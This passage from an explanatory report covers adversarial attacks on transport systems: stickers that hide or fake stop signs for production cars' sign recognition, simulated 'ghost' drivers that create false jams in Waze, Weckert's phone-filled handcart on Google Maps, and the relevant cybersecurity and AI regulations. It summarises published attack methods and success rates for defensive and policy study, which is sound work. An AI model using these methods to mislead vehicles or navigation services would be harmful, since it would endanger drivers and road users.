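The failures also leave some doubt, because an attack that worked one time in three would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. For safety, the cars drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. The cars had far more time to recognise each sign than they would in traffic, which probably made hiding it harder. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they could not assess attacks that work only at night. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision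 Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one such attack, which uses stickers that reflect a car's own headlights.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high to be a minimum, because they counted the sales of five brands but tested cars from only four, and they assumed that all of a brand's cars recognise signs in the same way as the one model tested.

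### Why remembering a sign helps and harms

During these tests, the researchers noticed that some cars kept a sign in memory after it was out of view. To study this, they displayed a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its location.

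Such a memory makes signs harder to hide, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once on its way there. It also makes false signs more effective, because one wrong detection is enough. Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout the approach is

pⁿ

and the chance of making the car detect a false sign at least once is

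1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating a false sign 97% of the time. The usual success rate, averaged over the whole approach, would be 50% in both cases. (In reality the chances aren't independent, because the car passes the same sticker in the same light.)

Wang and colleagues then recalculated how well the published attacks would work on a car with this kind of memory. They photographed the altered stop signs outdoors from up to 30 metres away, tested them on research networks whose weights the attacker knew, and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

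| Attack that hides a stop sign | Average over all distances | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 always hid the sign at distances of 25 to 30 metres but did so only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs would probably detect the sign at this closer range, just before it had to respond. Against systems with this kind of memory, the version of SIB that creates a false stop sign succeeded 87.6% of the time, almost twice as often as the version that hides a real one.

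The tests on the four cars fit this explanation less well. The only car that the stickers fooled remembered signs, and the only car that didn't remember them resisted all six attacks. Memory may still have helped the other cars, and Wang and colleagues call it only one possible major factor. Differences between the manufacturers' recognition software and the public networks probably mattered too, but the researchers couldn't examine the manufacturers' software.

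They concentrated on hiding signs and didn't try to make the production cars display false ones, which their calculations suggest would be easier. They judged success only by what the car displayed to its driver. A driver who can see the real sign may ignore a missing symbol on the dashboard, but a car that sets its own speed from the signs would have no such check. The researchers reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars.

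### False drivers in Waze

Navigation services are easier to reach than a car's sensors because they accept position reports from ordinary phones. Google's Waze app estimates traffic speeds from its users' reports and directs drivers around jams. A phone needs no certificate to send these reports. Waze is therefore a real-world setting for a question that the tests of traffic forecasts left open, which is whether false readings can change the route a driver is told to take.

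In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues used software to imitate 15 drivers on a closed university campus. Waze displayed a traffic jam that didn't exist and changed its recommended route from a three-minute drive of 1.5 km to a four-minute drive of 1.6 km. The false jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers had stopped. The researchers tried to make the simulated drivers behave like real ones, but Waze still reported the jam without this disguise.

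*Ghost Riders*, by a different team (Wang, Wang and colleagues), reports similar tests on three roads in Texas and then on 18 others in five US states and British Columbia. When nobody else on the road was using Waze, one imaginary vehicle was always enough to create a false jam. When the researchers added imaginary vehicles that reported normal speeds, they could still create a false jam if the slow vehicles outnumbered the fast ones. Waze also rerouted the researchers' test account when a detour appeared quicker than the road with the false jam.

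The team worked on empty rural roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., to protect real drivers, and stopped two tests because other Waze users came near. The experiments therefore show that false reports could change a recommended route, but not how many drivers would follow it or how much time they would lose.

The tests don't show that a neural network was at fault. Waze's developers hadn't published their method, so Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast vehicles along the same road and looked for a formula that matched the speed on the map. This one did:

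S = (S₁N₁ + S̄N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Here N₁ and S₁ are the number and speed of the vehicles in the larger group, N₂ is the number in the smaller group, and S̄ is the plain average speed of all the vehicles. With three vehicles at 10 mph and one at 30 mph, the plain average is 15 mph but the formula gives 11.25 mph. Favouring the majority protects the map against one faulty phone but helps an attacker who controls most of the phones on a road.

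A simple weighted average can thus explain the displayed speeds and the false jams without a learned model, though Waze might have used one elsewhere, for example to predict journey times. The service was vulnerable because it couldn't tell whether a reported vehicle existed.

The false jams didn't appear on Google Maps, although it already used some Waze data. False reports of accidents, roadworks and objects on the road did appear there, about two minutes after the researchers entered them in Waze. False data in one service can therefore affect another, depending on which data they share.

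*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), an earlier version of the study, proposes a defence in which the service asks phones that are close together to confirm it, then stores a link between them. Real phones would gradually form many links. Fake phones could connect to the rest only through the few real phones that the attacker owns, so they would form an isolated group that software can detect. The researchers tested this defence in simulations. A new user who rarely meets others might look suspicious at first, and the service would have to collect sensitive data about who has been near whom.

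Waze made several changes after the researchers contacted it. In January 2016, it stopped collecting phones' positions while the app was running only in the background, according to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016). This change addressed a privacy risk, since the same imaginary vehicles could also be used to track real users. A journalist let the team track her for three days and described the result in Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*.

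After her first report on the tracking, Waze said it had added safeguards within 24 hours. It also complained of "severe misconceptions" in the press and, according to NoCamels, maintained that hackers couldn't really create false jams. Yet according to the statement in PhoneArena's *Waze closes exploit that allowed ghost drivers to track users*, the changes "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior", which implies that they could affect it before. Wang and colleagues, who were working with Waze by then, say their own reports led to significant improvements in its security and privacy. The published tests describe the service before those safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how easily someone could deceive it in 2026.

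### 99 phones in Google Maps

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones through Berlin. According to the project's page, *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), this turned a green street red on Google Maps, which is how the app marks a traffic jam. CNN reported that the streets in his video look empty. Weckert said one of the false jams went past Google's Berlin office.

The evidence that he diverted any cars is weaker. In Vice's *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps using a red wagon*, he says the phones would send drivers onto other routes and might cause a real jam elsewhere. But in a passage of the interview that appears in Street Art Utopia's *99 Smartphones On A Wagon Creates ‘Traffic Jams’ on Google Maps* (2022), he calls the effect on traffic his "subjective feeling". He didn't count cars or compare the streets with similar ones nearby.

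Google didn't dispute the demonstration. A spokesperson told CNN that the company enjoyed creative uses of its maps and that they helped it improve the service. In a longer statement quoted by CarAdvice, Google said that its traffic data came from several sources, including phones with location services switched on. It added that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but couldn't yet identify wagons. Google didn't specify in either statement what kind of model reported a jam based on the phones' positions.

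Unlike the imaginary drivers in Waze, Weckert's phones were real and were moving slowly along the street, so their reports were true. The false jam appeared because Google Maps treated the phones as if they were in cars, and an accurate calculation of their average speed would still have produced it. Adding 99 phones to an empty street is also too large a change to count as an adversarial example.

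The same mistake can happen without an attacker. Weckert told Android Authority that he got the idea at a May Day demonstration, when he noticed that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although there were no cars nearby. The phones of the slow-moving crowd had the same effect as the phones in his handcart.

A service could reduce this error with a classifier that works out from each trace how its owner is travelling. Google partly does this by distinguishing cars from motorcycles, although it doesn't say how. If the classifier were a neural network, an attacker could use the attacks on trajectory classification described earlier to alter the traces of pedestrians or imaginary phones until the network labelled them as cars.

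### Attacks, intrusions and errors

Researchers and an artist ran these tests and published what they had done. Malicious incidents are harder to classify, because false data, a break-in and an ordinary software error can all cause the same wrong decision. Classifying an incident as an attack on a learned model requires evidence that someone deliberately altered the model's inputs or training data and that this changed its output. Stealing a fleet's customer records or disabling its servers is a serious intrusion, but not an attack on the model.

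Gupta and Passerone mention two well-known fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and the other an Uber test vehicle that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They cite them to show that vision systems lack robustness, not as examples of attacks. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian without interference may well be easier to deceive on purpose, but the crashes aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

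People have falsified the data behind transport and map services for money or amusement. Wang and colleagues cite Uber drivers who invented rides to earn bonuses, and CNN reports that pranksters drew false landmarks on Google's maps, which led the company to suspend its public editing tool in 2015. Neither source shows that they did this by fooling a learned model, and the Uber drivers needed only a record of a ride that never took place.

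A malicious attack on a learned model could easily go unrecorded. If an automated car brakes for no visible reason, its owner will probably suspect a software fault. To discover an attack, an investigator would need the sensor data from just before the braking, the model version that was running, and an independent record of what was on the road. The cardboard in the lidar trial could be gone within a minute, and the false jams in Waze disappeared in about half an hour.

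Manufacturers and service operators are best placed to recognise an attack because they hold the data. They may have good reasons not to publish a weakness before they have corrected it, as the agreement to keep the sign-recognition cars anonymous shows. A small number of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and equally weak evidence that many remain hidden, since criminals often have simpler ways to make money or cause damage.

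### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. It took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must identify and manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, test whether its protections work, and report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. These reports could reveal attacks that never become public.

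The regulation lists forged V2X and satellite-positioning messages and Sybil attacks as threats, but it doesn't explicitly require tests with adversarial examples. A manufacturer would have to test its trajectory predictor against a crafted path only if its own risk assessment, or the authority, identified that as a relevant threat. The regulation governs the approval of vehicles, so it doesn't cover a city's signal controller or a navigation service.

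The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can assess risk. They list what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes of attack, rate how feasible and harmful each one is, and decide how to treat the risk. The method can cover attacks on neural networks, but the standard doesn't require a particular adversarial test or set a maximum success rate for attacks on a model.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It extends older vehicle safety standards to AI components that malfunction or don't perform well enough. That includes their robustness, but the focus is safety engineering rather than defence against an intelligent attacker. The document is a publicly available specification, an early form of standard that companies may choose to follow, so it doesn't oblige carmakers to run adversarial tests.

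Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems must take measures against such attacks "where appropriate". Providers would find it hard to show that their measures work without testing them, but the article doesn't specify which attacks to test against or how strong they should be.

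High-risk systems under the Act include safety components used in managing and operating road traffic. Whether this covers a learned signal controller is debatable. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that protect people or infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A program that checks for dangerous signal settings fits that description better than one that decides which approach gets the next green. The same text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which probably leaves out most misbehaviour and intrusion detectors.

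The Act applies mostly indirectly to software inside cars. Vehicles stay under the EU's type-approval laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Whether carmakers must test perception models against adversarial examples will therefore depend on how the Commission words those rules.
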